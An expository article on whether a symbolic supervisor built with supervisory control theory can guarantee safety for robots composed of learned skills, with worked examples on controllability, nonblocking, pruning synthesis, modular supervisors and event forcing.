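# Can a symbolic supervisor guarantee safety for compositions of learned skills?

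## Learned skills, supervisors and what a guarantee means

Supervisory control of learned skills organises a robot's software in two layers. In the lower layer, each learned skill is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and joint readings into movement for one subtask, such as opening a fridge or grasping a bottle. The upper layer is a supervisor, usually a small finite automaton, that tracks what has happened so far and determines which skills may start next, but does not move the joints itself.

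A symbolic supervisor is appealing because people can analyse it far better than the learned skills beneath it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes learned robot policies as hard to interpret, unreliable outside their training conditions and vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a thesis on placing symbolic structure over learned skills, also describes such policies as giving only weak guarantees about what will happen. An automaton with a few dozen states is much simpler, and a computer can enumerate everything it can do. The hope is that checking the supervisor will give a guarantee for the whole robot.

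### What a skill is

The usual formal definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy improves through trial and reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls a skill an option and defines it by three components $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops on reaching $s$. Once an option starts, the robot follows $\pi$ until the option stops, and only then chooses its next option.

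A skill that opens a fridge might have an initiation set made up of the states in which the robot stands within arm's reach of a closed fridge with an empty gripper. Its policy reaches for the handle, grips it and pulls. Its termination condition should stop the skill when the door is open or when something has gone wrong, for example when the handle has slipped and the robot has rolled too far back to reach it. Sutton and colleagues allow for both cases. They also allow a time-out, which needs a slightly more general kind of option because the decision to stop depends on how long the skill has been running as well as on the current state.

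In this definition, $\beta$ marks when a skill ends but doesn't record how it ended. A supervisor has to distinguish "door open" from "handle slipped", so a supervised skill also needs a list of outcomes, one for each way it can end. A designer also can't assume that a learned skill comes with a reliable termination condition. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated household robot from networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. These networks lack a reliable stop signal, so the team gave each skill a time-step limit and used a separate vision-language model to judge from the images whether the skill had finished.

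A skill's entry set is another name for its initiation set. Its exit set contains the physical states in which the skill ends when it succeeds.

### Events, automata and supervisors

A supervisor works with events, which are instantaneous, named changes such as "open-fridge starts" or "handle slipped". The basic theory keeps the order of events but discards their timing. The smallest example in Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. The event *start* takes the machine from idle to working, *finish* takes it from working back to idle, *breakdown* takes it from working to down, and *repair* takes it from down to idle. The same model describes a skill equally well.

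A set of states joined by event-labelled arrows in this way is an automaton. Its language is the set of event sequences that one can produce by following the arrows from the initial state. The sequence *start, finish, start, breakdown* belongs to the machine's language, and *start, start* does not. The designer marks the states that count as a finished task. With idle marked, the completed sequences are

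$$(\textit{start}\ \textit{finish} \;+\; \textit{start}\ \textit{breakdown}\ \textit{repair})^*,$$

where $+$ means "or" and the star means "any number of times".

The plant is the automaton that models everything the supervisor acts on: the robot, its learned skills and their surroundings. The specification is a language containing the event sequences that the designer is willing to permit. After each event, the supervisor uses the sequence so far to determine which events to permit next. It can refuse controllable events, such as the start of a skill, but must always permit uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown.

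Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics*, illustrate supervisory control with a robot that fetches milk. The robot opens the fridge, which is a controllable event. An uncontrollable event then indicates whether there is milk inside. If there is, the supervisor permits "take milk" and "close fridge"; if not, it permits only "close fridge". Either way, the robot cannot begin anything else while the fridge is open.

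A supervisor cannot prevent uncontrollable events, so it has to act before they can cause harm. In a navigation example from *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), a disturbance can push the robot from location 4 into location 6, which is dangerous. A safe supervisor therefore has to keep the robot out of location 4. The theory's synthesis algorithm works out such restrictions automatically.

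### Where the theory came from

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the early 1980s. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers working on factories, traffic or databases at the time had simulation languages, queueing models and hand-built coordination code, but largely lacked a method for computing a controller from a description of the problem. They also often did not clearly separate the controller from the thing it controlled. Ramadge and Wonham separated the two and modelled both as automata.

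Reactions ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists found the automata trivial, control engineers found them irrelevant, and one anonymous reviewer wrote that they "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to receive the main paper, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, published it in 1987. The paper reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the permitted one. According to Wonham and colleagues, the word "supervisor" was chosen because a controller conventionally makes things happen, while this agent only prevents them. By 2018 they still counted few realistic industrial uses, though the model for one of these, the patient support system of an MRI scanner, had more than six billion states.

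Ramadge and Wonham had listed robotics among the theory's domains from early on. Roboticists turned to it because of practical problems with their own coordination code. Lopes and colleagues describe the usual code for robot swarms as ad hoc and difficult to maintain, analyse or verify. Even when the design was formally verified, somebody then wrote the program by hand, and it might not match the design. Lopes and colleagues instead generated the code directly from the supervisor and tested it on up to 600 physical robots. In the same year, *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) linked the theory to AI research. It gave a provably correct reduction to supervisory control from behaviour composition, the AI problem of assembling a wanted behaviour out of available ones.

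Learned skills fit the scheme easily, since a supervisor can stop a skill from starting without looking inside it. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) synthesises robot supervisors with this interface, in which a capability runs and reports success or failure, and the supervisor then picks the next one. It uses reactive synthesis, a relative of Ramadge and Wonham's method that computes a controller from requirements in temporal logic.

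### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, such as the robot starting a new activity with the fridge open. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as the milk reaching the table. A finite record of events can prove that the robot broke a safety requirement but not a liveness requirement, because the milk may still arrive later. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied (safety), must visit the break room at least once, and must keep returning to two offices forever (both liveness).

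Safety alone is a poor specification because a robot that never starts anything will often satisfy it. The original theory handles progress by requiring the supervised system to be nonblocking, meaning that some marked state must remain reachable from every state the system can enter. This is weaker than liveness. A robot that can always retry a failed grasp is nonblocking even if the grasp fails every time, because success remains possible. Wonham and colleagues also describe later extensions to infinite sequences, which can directly express the requirement that something eventually happens.

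Even a specification that includes "eventually" may not ensure that the robot makes progress. A liveness guarantee usually has to assume something about the environment, such as that a grasp will succeed if the robot retries it often enough. The specification then has the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot makes progress", and a controller can satisfy it by steering the robot into a situation where the assumptions fail. Conner and colleagues encountered a related problem in practice. When retries were formalised in one way, the synthesis tool could return strategies that were formally correct but entered cycles from which the goal was unreachable. They now audit every strategy before running it on a robot.

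### Why chains of skills fail

Sutton and colleagues define the composition of two options as running the first until it ends and then running the second, and they omit the second if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. Most of the trouble with composing skills comes from this case, where one skill ends in a state from which the next cannot start. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the view of a skill as a funnel that takes a wide set of starting states to a narrow set of final ones. A chain of funnels works if each skill's exit set lies inside the next skill's entry set.

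Even with a perfect fit, small failure rates at each step compound over a long task. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) counts about fifteen steps in finding two condiments and putting them on the top shelf of a fridge. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed 46% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed 21% of the time. Making one step perfect would then raise task success by only about two percentage points, because the other steps could still fail.

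Measured chains can do much worse than this. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, studied simulated kitchen tasks such as opening a drawer, placing a bowl on a plate and then placing a bowl in the cabinet. On the ten worst-affected three-skill chains, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each began from its own standard starting state. Independence would predict success for about half of the full chains. The actual rate was 7.6%. (These chains are the severe tail. Across the whole benchmark the relative drop was about half.)

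The team then used the simulator to find out why chains failed. In a diagnostic run, 9.8% of chains succeeded. Resetting the robot's arm after a stall raised this only to 13.2%, but restoring the whole scene raised it to 51.8%, close to the rate expected if the skills succeeded independently. The object that the next skill had to handle was usually within about a centimetre of its normal place. Most of the failures came from drawers left open and other objects that earlier skills had moved. This makes it harder to specify a skill's entry set, because the states that matter may involve things the skill never touches.

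Rui and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger networks. Their grasping skill succeeded in 28 of 29 trials from clean snapshots and their navigation skill in 27 of 35, but full household runs completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps. A skill could meet its own success condition and still leave the robot unable to continue, for example by opening a door in a way that left the next target out of view.

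Training can reduce these "hand-off" failures. *LodeStar* (2025) lists earlier remedies, including retraining each skill from its predecessor's final states and shaping rewards so that each skill ends where the next can start. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of the retraining remedy: run the trained skill many times, store the simulator state at each success, and train the next skill from states drawn at random from that set. This prepares the next skill for successful hand-offs in one order. A supervisor that permits several orders, or a retry after a failure, will start skills from states that the procedure never sampled.

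### Three things people call a guarantee

The strongest kind of guarantee is a theorem about every run of a model. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) give such a theorem for learned arm motion in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*. They divide the robot's positions and velocities into a finite grid in which every motion the modelled arm can make has a counterpart. They then compute a controller that avoids obstacles and reaches the goal region in finite time from the starting states it covers. Their supervisor overrides individual control inputs during the motion, so it intervenes at a much finer level than a supervisor that only decides whether a skill may start. The theorem covers every disturbance within a stated bound, but not larger ones such as a hard shove. The bound has to account for outside forces as well as measurement and motor errors.

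A probability bound is a weaker guarantee, but often easier to get. It limits how often something goes wrong, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to compute it. Wagh and colleagues set the threshold of their stall detector by conformal calibration, a statistical method that derives such a bound from a sample of successful runs. They note that the formal guarantee may not hold at the handover between skills, because the states there differ from the calibration data. They needed the detector to work at the handover, so they chose its operating point by experiment, accepting a 7% false-alarm rate to catch 95% of stalls.

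The third sense is a record of tests without failure. In isolated trials, Rui and colleagues recorded six successes out of six for placing an object on a surface and seven out of seven for opening a door. At the usual 95% confidence level, seven out of seven is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 35%. Even that figure holds only if the trials were independent and resembled later use, and the chained runs did not resemble the isolated trials. Searching for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is a more demanding test, but a search that finds none proves nothing about the runs it did not try.

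These meanings are easy to confuse. A designer may prove a theorem about the automaton, test the skills separately, and then describe the whole robot as "guaranteed safe", although the theorem assumes that each skill behaves as its symbol in the model specifies.

### The question

The supervisor considered here can only permit or refuse the start of a skill. It cannot replace an individual unsafe action, as a shield does, or switch the robot to a backup controller in mid-motion, as runtime assurance does. Can such a supervisor provide a theorem about the physical robot, a probability bound, or only a good test record? Does the answer differ between safety and liveness? What must be true of the skills, the reports the supervisor receives and the plant model for the answer to hold?

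## Computing a supervisor: controllability and nonblocking

Supervisory control theory includes a theorem about every run of a model and an algorithm that builds the supervisor. Both depend on which events the supervisor cannot prevent. An example small enough to work by hand shows why.

A robot must pass two parts through a tray that holds one at a time. The skill LOAD picks up the next part and puts it on the tray, and the skill UNLOAD takes it off. The supervisor can prevent either skill from starting, but once a skill is running, its outcome is an uncontrollable event. LOAD ends with "loaded". UNLOAD ends with "unloaded", or with "missed" if the gripper closed on nothing and the part is still on the tray. The supervisor observes every outcome, and for now the model contains every possible outcome.

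Suppose that nobody trained LOAD to check whether the tray is free. The plant model then has to let LOAD start on a full tray. UNLOAD can start only when there is a part to take off, and only one skill runs at a time. If $k$ is the number of parts that have already passed through (0 or 1), the plant has these states:

| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| $E_k$ | tray empty, robot idle | start LOAD → $L_k$ |
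| $L_k$ | LOAD running, tray empty | loaded → $F_k$ |
| $F_k$ | tray full, robot idle | start UNLOAD → $U_k$; start LOAD → $C_k$ |
| $U_k$ | UNLOAD running | unloaded → $E_{k+1}$; missed → $F_k$ |
| $C_k$ | LOAD running, tray already full | loaded → $X$ |
| $X$ | two parts on the tray | nothing |
| $E_2$ | both parts through | nothing |

That makes twelve states. The robot begins in $E_0$, and $E_2$ is the only marked state. The designer forbids $X$.

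### Which behaviour a supervisor can enforce

Let $K$ be the set of event sequences that the designer permits, and $\overline{K}$ the set of all their prefixes, meaning every beginning of a permitted sequence, including the whole of it. Let $L$ be the language of the plant and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham call $K$ controllable if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

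If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event after a permitted prefix, the prefix extended by that event must also be permitted.

The requirement "never two parts on the tray" fails this test. The sequence *start LOAD, loaded, start LOAD* satisfies it because the second part is still in the gripper. But *loaded* can occur next, which puts the second part on top of the first, and no supervisor can disable that event.

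Nonblocking has an equally short definition. Let $L^S$ be the set of sequences that the plant can produce under supervisor $S$, and $L^S_m$ the set of those that end in a marked state. The supervisor is nonblocking if

$$\overline{L^S_m} = L^S,$$

so that everything the supervised plant can do is the beginning of a finished job.

Let $L_m$ be the set of plant sequences that end in a marked state, and let $K$ be a nonempty subset of it. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a nonblocking supervisor whose finished sequences are exactly $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is controllable and $\overline{K} \cap L_m = K$. The equation requires any permitted prefix that ends in a marked state to belong to $K$, so the designer cannot treat some finished jobs as unfinished. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) drops the equation by letting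 the supervisor define which sequences count as finished, which leaves controllability as the only condition.

It is easy to see why controllability is the right condition. If $K$ is controllable, the supervisor can permit all uncontrollable events, plus every controllable event that keeps the sequence inside $\overline{K}$. Uncontrollable events cannot lead outside, so the plant produces exactly the sequences in $\overline{K}$. If $K$ is not controllable, an uncontrollable event can carry some permitted prefix outside $\overline{K}$, and a supervisor that permits the prefix has no way to exclude what follows. (A supervisor that cannot see every event also needs $K$ to be observable, a condition that *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) includes in its statement of the theorem.)

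### The pruning algorithm

When a specification is not controllable, the designer can still ask for the largest controllable part of it. The algorithm that finds this part works on an automaton that combines the plant with the specification, so that each state records both what the plant is doing and whatever history the specification depends on. In the tray example the count $k$ already does this. The algorithm then prunes:

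1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and keep going until there are none left.
3. Delete every state that can no longer reach a marked state.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2.

The algorithm must return to step 2 because step 3 may delete a state that an uncontrollable event can still reach. The supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a remaining state. If the initial state has been deleted, no supervisor exists.

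The loop must end, because each round deletes at least one state and there are finitely many. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) gives a version that needs at most as many rounds as the specification automaton has states. Wonham and Ramadge describe the same computation as a fixed-point iteration in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*. They start from $K_0 = K$ and apply an operator $\Omega$, $K_{j+1} = \Omega(K_j)$, until the language stops changing. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the pruning loop to forcible events, such as a stop that the supervisor can trigger before something worse happens.

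On the tray, step 1 deletes $X$. Step 2 deletes $C_0$ and $C_1$, because "loaded" leads from both to $X$. The only way into $C_0$ or $C_1$ is to start LOAD in $F_0$ or $F_1$, and a start is controllable, so the deletions stop there. Step 3 deletes nothing, because every remaining state can still reach $E_2$. Nine states remain, and the supervisor's only rule is to refuse LOAD while the tray is full.

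The algorithm derived that rule from the specification. The designer had forbidden two parts on the tray, and the algorithm moved the prohibition back to the last event that the supervisor could refuse. Teaching LOAD to notice a full tray *some* of the time would not change the result, because step 2 would still delete the state as long as "loaded" remained possible in $C_k$.

### An outcome with no way back

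Now suppose UNLOAD can also end with "dropped", which leaves the part on the floor, where no skill can pick it up. This adds two states, $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, with no way out of either. The designer has not forbidden them, since a part on the floor may be harmless.

Steps 1 and 2 delete $X$, $C_0$ and $C_1$ as before. Step 3 now deletes $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, because the job can't be finished from there. Step 2 then deletes $U_0$ and $U_1$, because "dropped" leads from them to deleted states. This leaves $F_0$ and $F_1$ with no permitted skill. LOAD ends only in those two states, and in $E_0$ and $E_1$ the robot can only start LOAD. The next pass of step 3 therefore deletes everything except $E_2$, which the robot can no longer reach. The initial state is among those deleted, so no supervisor exists.

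This may seem a harsh verdict on a robot that drops one part in ten thousand, but the basic theory has no probabilities. An uncontrollable event is either possible or impossible, and a possible one counts in full. (If the designer simply leaves "dropped" out of the model, the algorithm returns the nine-state supervisor, and its guarantee doesn't cover a part on the floor.)

Adding a RECOVER skill solves the problem. It starts in $Z_k$ and ends either with "recovered", which puts the part back on the tray and leads to $F_k$, or with "not recovered", which leads back to $Z_k$. The plant now has sixteen states. Pruning deletes $X$, $C_0$ and $C_1$ and then stops, because every other state has a path to $E_2$. Thirteen states remain, and the only rule is again to refuse LOAD while the tray is full.

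RECOVER doesn't have to succeed often, because the algorithm only checks that success is possible, but none of RECOVER's outcomes may be a dead end. If RECOVER could also crush the part and make the job impossible to finish, pruning would delete the state in which RECOVER runs, then $Z_k$, then $U_k$, and finally the initial state, as before. A designer who adds a recovery skill for each failure has to keep adding them until every possible outcome leaves some way to finish.

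A designer can also make the algorithm return a supervisor by marking more states, which is easier than training a skill but changes what the guarantee means. If $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are marked as acceptable endings, the algorithm returns a supervisor without RECOVER, and the guarantee is then that the robot can always either finish or end up with a part on the floor. If $E_0$ is marked instead, the algorithm returns a supervisor that is safe and nonblocking but never lets LOAD start, so the robot does nothing.

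### Why the supervisor refuses no more than it must

A safe supervisor can still disable far more events than it needs to. The pruned automaton avoids this because unions of controllable languages are controllable. Suppose $K_1$ and $K_2$ are controllable and $s$ is a prefix of some sequence in their union. Then $s$ is a prefix of a sequence in at least one of them, say $K_1$. If the plant can follow $s$ with an uncontrollable event $u$, then $su$ is also a prefix of a sequence in $K_1$, because $K_1$ is controllable. So $su$ is a prefix of a sequence in the union, as controllability requires.

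The argument works for any number of languages, so the union of all the controllable languages inside $K$ is also controllable. This union is the largest controllable language inside $K$, and a supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive. It may be empty, as it was when the robot could drop a part and had no way to recover it.

The pruning algorithm finds this language because it deletes only states that every safe, nonblocking supervisor must avoid. To be safe, a supervisor must keep the plant out of forbidden states and out of any state from which an uncontrollable event may lead to one. To be nonblocking as well, it must keep the plant out of states from which it cannot finish using only the remaining states.

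The designer thus has one best solution to look for and need not choose among alternatives that are each permissive in different ways. Ramadge and Wonham warn that this does not hold in some extensions of their model that allow for communication delays or simultaneous events.

### Any policy may choose among the permitted skills

When the supervisor permits several skills, something else must choose among them, such as a planner, a language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The safety guarantee does not depend on how well it chooses.

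Let $L^\pi$ be the set of sequences that can occur when a policy $\pi$ chooses only among starts that the supervisor permits. The policy can leave options unused, but it cannot add any, so

$$L^\pi \subseteq L^S \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

Every sequence in $L^S$ is safe, so every sequence in $L^\pi$ is safe too. The proof doesn't require analysing the policy, so it holds for a random policy, one trained on the wrong reward, and even one trained to cause collisions. A policy can also learn by trial and error under the supervisor, and its early mistakes will be inefficient but safe within the model.

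Unlike safety, the nonblocking guarantee can be lost when a policy chooses among the actions the supervisor allows. Safety is a property of each sequence on its own, so removing some sequences cannot make the system unsafe. Nonblocking requires every unfinished sequence to have a continuation that completes the task, and a bad policy may remove those continuations. On the tray, a policy that never chooses UNLOAD will leave the first part there forever, because the supervisor can allow UNLOAD but cannot make the policy choose it.

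### Finishing stays possible, and nothing more

Even a policy that always chooses correctly may never finish, since UNLOAD can miss every time while the supervised tray stays nonblocking. This is a realistic failure for a learned skill, because a network that receives nearly the same image after each miss may well repeat the same bad grasp.

Researchers have proposed properties stronger than nonblocking. Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones and should always reach a service area within three moves. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor does not ensure this, because the vehicle can move back and forth between zones 3 and 4. They require that *every* path from an unmarked state reaches a marked one within $N$ events. This property is also preserved under unions, so a maximally permissive supervisor for it exists whenever any supervisor does. Jiao, Zhang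 and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, require every infinite run to keep returning to marked states. In their example, a robot under a supervisor built by earlier methods can circulate forever without recharging.

The supervisor cannot guarantee either of these stronger forms of progress on the tray. "Missed" is uncontrollable, so the supervisor can break the cycle of misses only by refusing UNLOAD at some point. The part then stays on the tray and the job cannot finish.

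The designer can bound the length of the job by assuming that UNLOAD never misses more than twice in a row. To encode this assumption, the designer adds a miss counter to the plant and removes "missed" as a possible outcome after two misses. Each part then takes two events to load, at most four for failed attempts to unload, and two for the successful attempt. The whole job takes at most 16 events, provided that the policy keeps starting permitted skills. This bound depends on the assumption about UNLOAD, which the synthesis algorithm cannot check.

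### The cost of computing it

For a plant with $m$ states and a specification with $n$, Ramadge and Wonham give a running time of order $m^2n^2$. This is manageable until the designer combines several components, because their state counts multiply. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about ten million states. Ten copies of the twelve-state tray would have about 62 billion.

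The finished supervisor can still be small. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals apart and ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms. The plant has 25 combined states, but the simplified supervisor needs only two. Essentially, once one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in. Finding the smallest possible supervisor is NP-complete, however, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

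Wonham and colleagues describe methods that handle large plants without listing their states. These methods store the plant and the supervisor as binary decision diagrams, which are compact representations of logical functions, and work on the diagrams directly. Another approach, modular synthesis, builds a separate supervisor for each requirement and permits an event only if all the supervisors permit it.

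Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the benefit with a small factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts out. The buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take from it when it is empty, and two rules set the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all four requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. The modular version uses a few small automata and permits the same behaviour. The automaton that prevents overflow tracks the number of empty slots minus the number of feeding machines at work, and prevents either feeding machine from starting when this reaches zero. As with the tray, the supervisor can't stop a machine from delivering a finished part, so it has to reserve a slot before the work begins.

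### Supervisors that block one another

Separately built supervisors are always safe together, because each one only removes behaviour and so cannot bring back an unsafe sequence. But together they may block, even if each is nonblocking alone. A badly chosen policy can also block while remaining safe, because it too only removes behaviour.

For example, two robot arms might share two zones, A and B. The left arm has to pass through A and then B, and the right arm through B and then A. One supervisor keeps the arms from being in A together, and another does the same for B. Each supervisor is nonblocking by itself. But if the left arm enters A while the right arm enters B, the supervisor for B prevents the left arm's next move and the supervisor for A prevents the right arm's, so neither arm can move again. A single supervisor built for both requirements would have kept one arm out until the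 other had finished.

Ramadge and Wonham give an exact test for this. Two languages $K_1$ and $K_2$ are nonconflicting if

$$\overline{K_1 \cap K_2} = \overline{K_1} \cap \overline{K_2},$$

which means that whenever both supervisors permit the beginning of a job, there is some way to finish it that both permit. If the languages of two nonblocking supervisors pass, the supervisors are nonblocking together. If they fail, the designer can add a coordinator, a further supervisor whose task is to steer the others away from deadlock, as Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, explain. The difficulty is that the check and the coordinator concern the whole system again. Wonham and colleagues call separately built supervisors "myopic" and point out that guaranteeing global nonblocking brings back the exponential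 cost that modular synthesis was meant to avoid.

Some systems have enough structure to avoid this. Goorden and colleagues studied models of large infrastructure in which the components share no events and each requirement has the form "this event needs that condition". In this form, the tray rule would be "start LOAD needs tray empty". They identified simple rules for such models under which the requirements already form a controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor, so synthesis is unnecessary. Under a looser set of rules, they draw a graph of the dependencies between components, and synthesis is needed only for the components involved in cycles, if there are any. This matters in practice because several standard synthesis methods ran out of memory on the full models.

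The way a designer divides a system also greatly affects the size of its supervisors. In *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025) arranged the synthesis problem as a tree of smaller problems. They tested several arrangements on part of a production cell in which a two-armed robot moves objects between tables and a press. An earlier arrangement produced supervisors with 18,118 states in total. Giving special treatment to one arm, on which many requirements depend, raised the total to 125,880. Doing the same for the robot at a lower level of the tree gave a total of 5,089. All these arrangements preserve safety and controllability. Nonblocking needs a separate check unless every requirement is a pure prohibition, meaning that it permits every prefix of any sequence it permits.

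### Using learning to find the supervisor

Learned components can also help build the supervisor. In an early example, *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Dai, Benini and colleagues, 2017) adapts L\*, an algorithm that infers an automaton from answers to queries about it. The adapted algorithm can construct a supervisor for each robot in a team of three, even without a prior model of the robot.

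More recent work uses learning to speed up the search. On-the-fly synthesis explores the plant one transition at a time from the initial state, instead of building all of it, and stops as soon as it can show that a controller exists or that none does. How much it has to explore depends on which transition it tries next. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (Ubukata, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to make this choice. A graph neural network encodes everything explored so far for the policy, whereas earlier learned policies relied mainly on the immediate next states. The new policy learned faster and generalised better than those policies in four of five benchmark domains. The exception was a highly symmetric domain with only local interactions.

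Such search policies can be fragile. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on an air-traffic problem, in which the controller has to prevent collisions between up to 15 aircraft using up to 15 altitude levels. The search could explore at most 10,000 transitions in each of the 225 instances. The team trained its policies on instances with two or three aircraft and one to three levels. Each policy did well on problems close to its training size, but success fell sharply on others. Averaging the choices of several policies solved more instances than any single policy did, and most of the gain came from the first two or three policies.

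A poor search policy slows synthesis but does not make the controller unsafe, because the policy only determines the order of exploration. The synthesis procedure still has to establish that the controller meets the specification. Similarly, mistakes by a policy that chooses among permitted skills reduce efficiency but not safety.

These faster methods have drawbacks, however. The 2025 method looks for a controller that permits at most one controllable event at a time. Such a controller can finish the job, but it leaves no choice to a learned policy that is supposed to select among skills. The 2026 method runs several networks at every step of the search, which makes it too slow for some robots that must rebuild their controller during operation. The 2026 paper suggests that a simpler, safe controller could take over while the new one is being computed.

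## Which parts of a learned skill a supervisor can stop

On the tray, the supervisor acts only when a skill is about to start. Once LOAD is running, the model contains no further event until "loaded". A real LOAD might run for 20 seconds, and a person could reach in at any point. A designer can place the gate at skill starts, add an interrupt, or check every low-level action:

| Where the supervisor can act | What the model has to cover | What can happen between two decisions |
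|---|---|---|
| Skill starts only | every way each skill can end | anything the skill does from start to finish |
| Skill starts, plus an interrupt | also the warnings that can arrive mid-skill, and the states in which an interrupt leaves the robot | whatever happens before a warning arrives and the robot comes to rest |
| Every low-level action | the effect of every action in every physical state | one control step |

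Gating every action leaves the least room for harm but needs by far the largest model. If a policy issues ten actions a second, a 20-second skill involves 200 decisions instead of one. An arm with seven joints and 100 distinguishable positions per joint has $10^{14}$ configurations, even without counting velocities or objects. Kumar and colleagues built a finite model of arm motion at the level of individual actions, and shields usually work at that level too. A start gate doesn't need this detail, but it has to treat the whole skill as a single step.

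### A hand in the workspace

Suppose that a person's hand may enter while LOAD is running, and the designer forbids contact between the hand and the moving arm. To keep the example small, the hand matters only during LOAD. The state $L_k$, in which LOAD runs toward an empty tray, then gains some neighbours:

| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| $L_k$ | LOAD running, no hand | loaded → $F_k$; hand enters → $H_k$ |
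| $H_k$ | LOAD running, hand inside | contact → $Y$; loaded → $F_k$; hand leaves → $L_k$; stop → $P_k$ |
| $P_k$ | arm stopped, hand inside | hand leaves → $Q_k$ |
| $Q_k$ | arm stopped, no hand | resume → $L_k$ |
| $Y$ | contact | nothing |

If the supervisor can only block a skill from starting, there is no "stop" event. The pruning algorithm deletes $Y$, then $H_k$ because "contact" is uncontrollable, then $L_k$ because "hand enters" is uncontrollable. The supervisor must therefore disable LOAD. The job can't finish without LOAD, so the algorithm also deletes the initial state, and no safe, nonblocking supervisor exists.

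A classical supervisor can only permit or refuse events, so adding "stop" as an ordinary controllable event doesn't help. In $H_k$ the supervisor can permit "stop", but "contact" can still happen first.

Michel Reniers and Kai Cai removed this limit in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. They let the designer declare some events forcible, so the supervisor can make them happen before any other event. An event may be forcible without being controllable. In their example, a controller can bring a plane's landing forward but can't prevent it. A stop command is normally both forcible and controllable.

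Forcing requires a weaker condition than controllability. A language $K$ is forcibly controllable if every prefix $s \in \overline{K}$ meets at least one of these conditions:

- every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after $s$ keeps the sequence inside $\overline{K}$;
- some forcible event after $s$ keeps the sequence inside $\overline{K}$, and $\overline{K}$ contains no continuation of $s$ by a non-forcible event.

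In a state that meets the second condition, the supervisor forces an event, which rules out every non-forcible event there, including welcome ones such as "loaded". Reniers and Cai proved that unions preserve forcible controllability, so a maximally permissive supervisor still exists whenever any suitable supervisor does.

Standard synthesis deletes any state with an uncontrollable event that leads to a deleted state. Their algorithm keeps such a state if it also has a forcible event that leads to a surviving state. It records the state as a forcing state and removes its non-forcible events. This can cut off a path to a marked state, so the algorithm has to check for nonblocking again. If a later round deletes every state that the forcible events lead to, the algorithm deletes the forcing state too. Forcing does not change the order of the worst-case running time.

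In the hand example, $H_k$ remains as a forcing state, with "stop" as the only event left. $L_k$ also remains, because the hand's entry no longer leads to a deleted state. The supervisor permits LOAD on an empty tray, stops the arm whenever a hand enters, and permits "resume" once the hand has left. The job may never finish if the hand stays, but finishing is still possible.

This works only because the model has a state between the warning and the harm. If the designer forbade $H_k$ itself, so that no hand could ever be inside while the arm moves, the supervisor would have to force a stop in $L_k$, before the hand enters. It can't predict when a hand will enter, so it would have to stop every LOAD as soon as it started. "Loaded" could then never occur, and pruning would again leave nothing.

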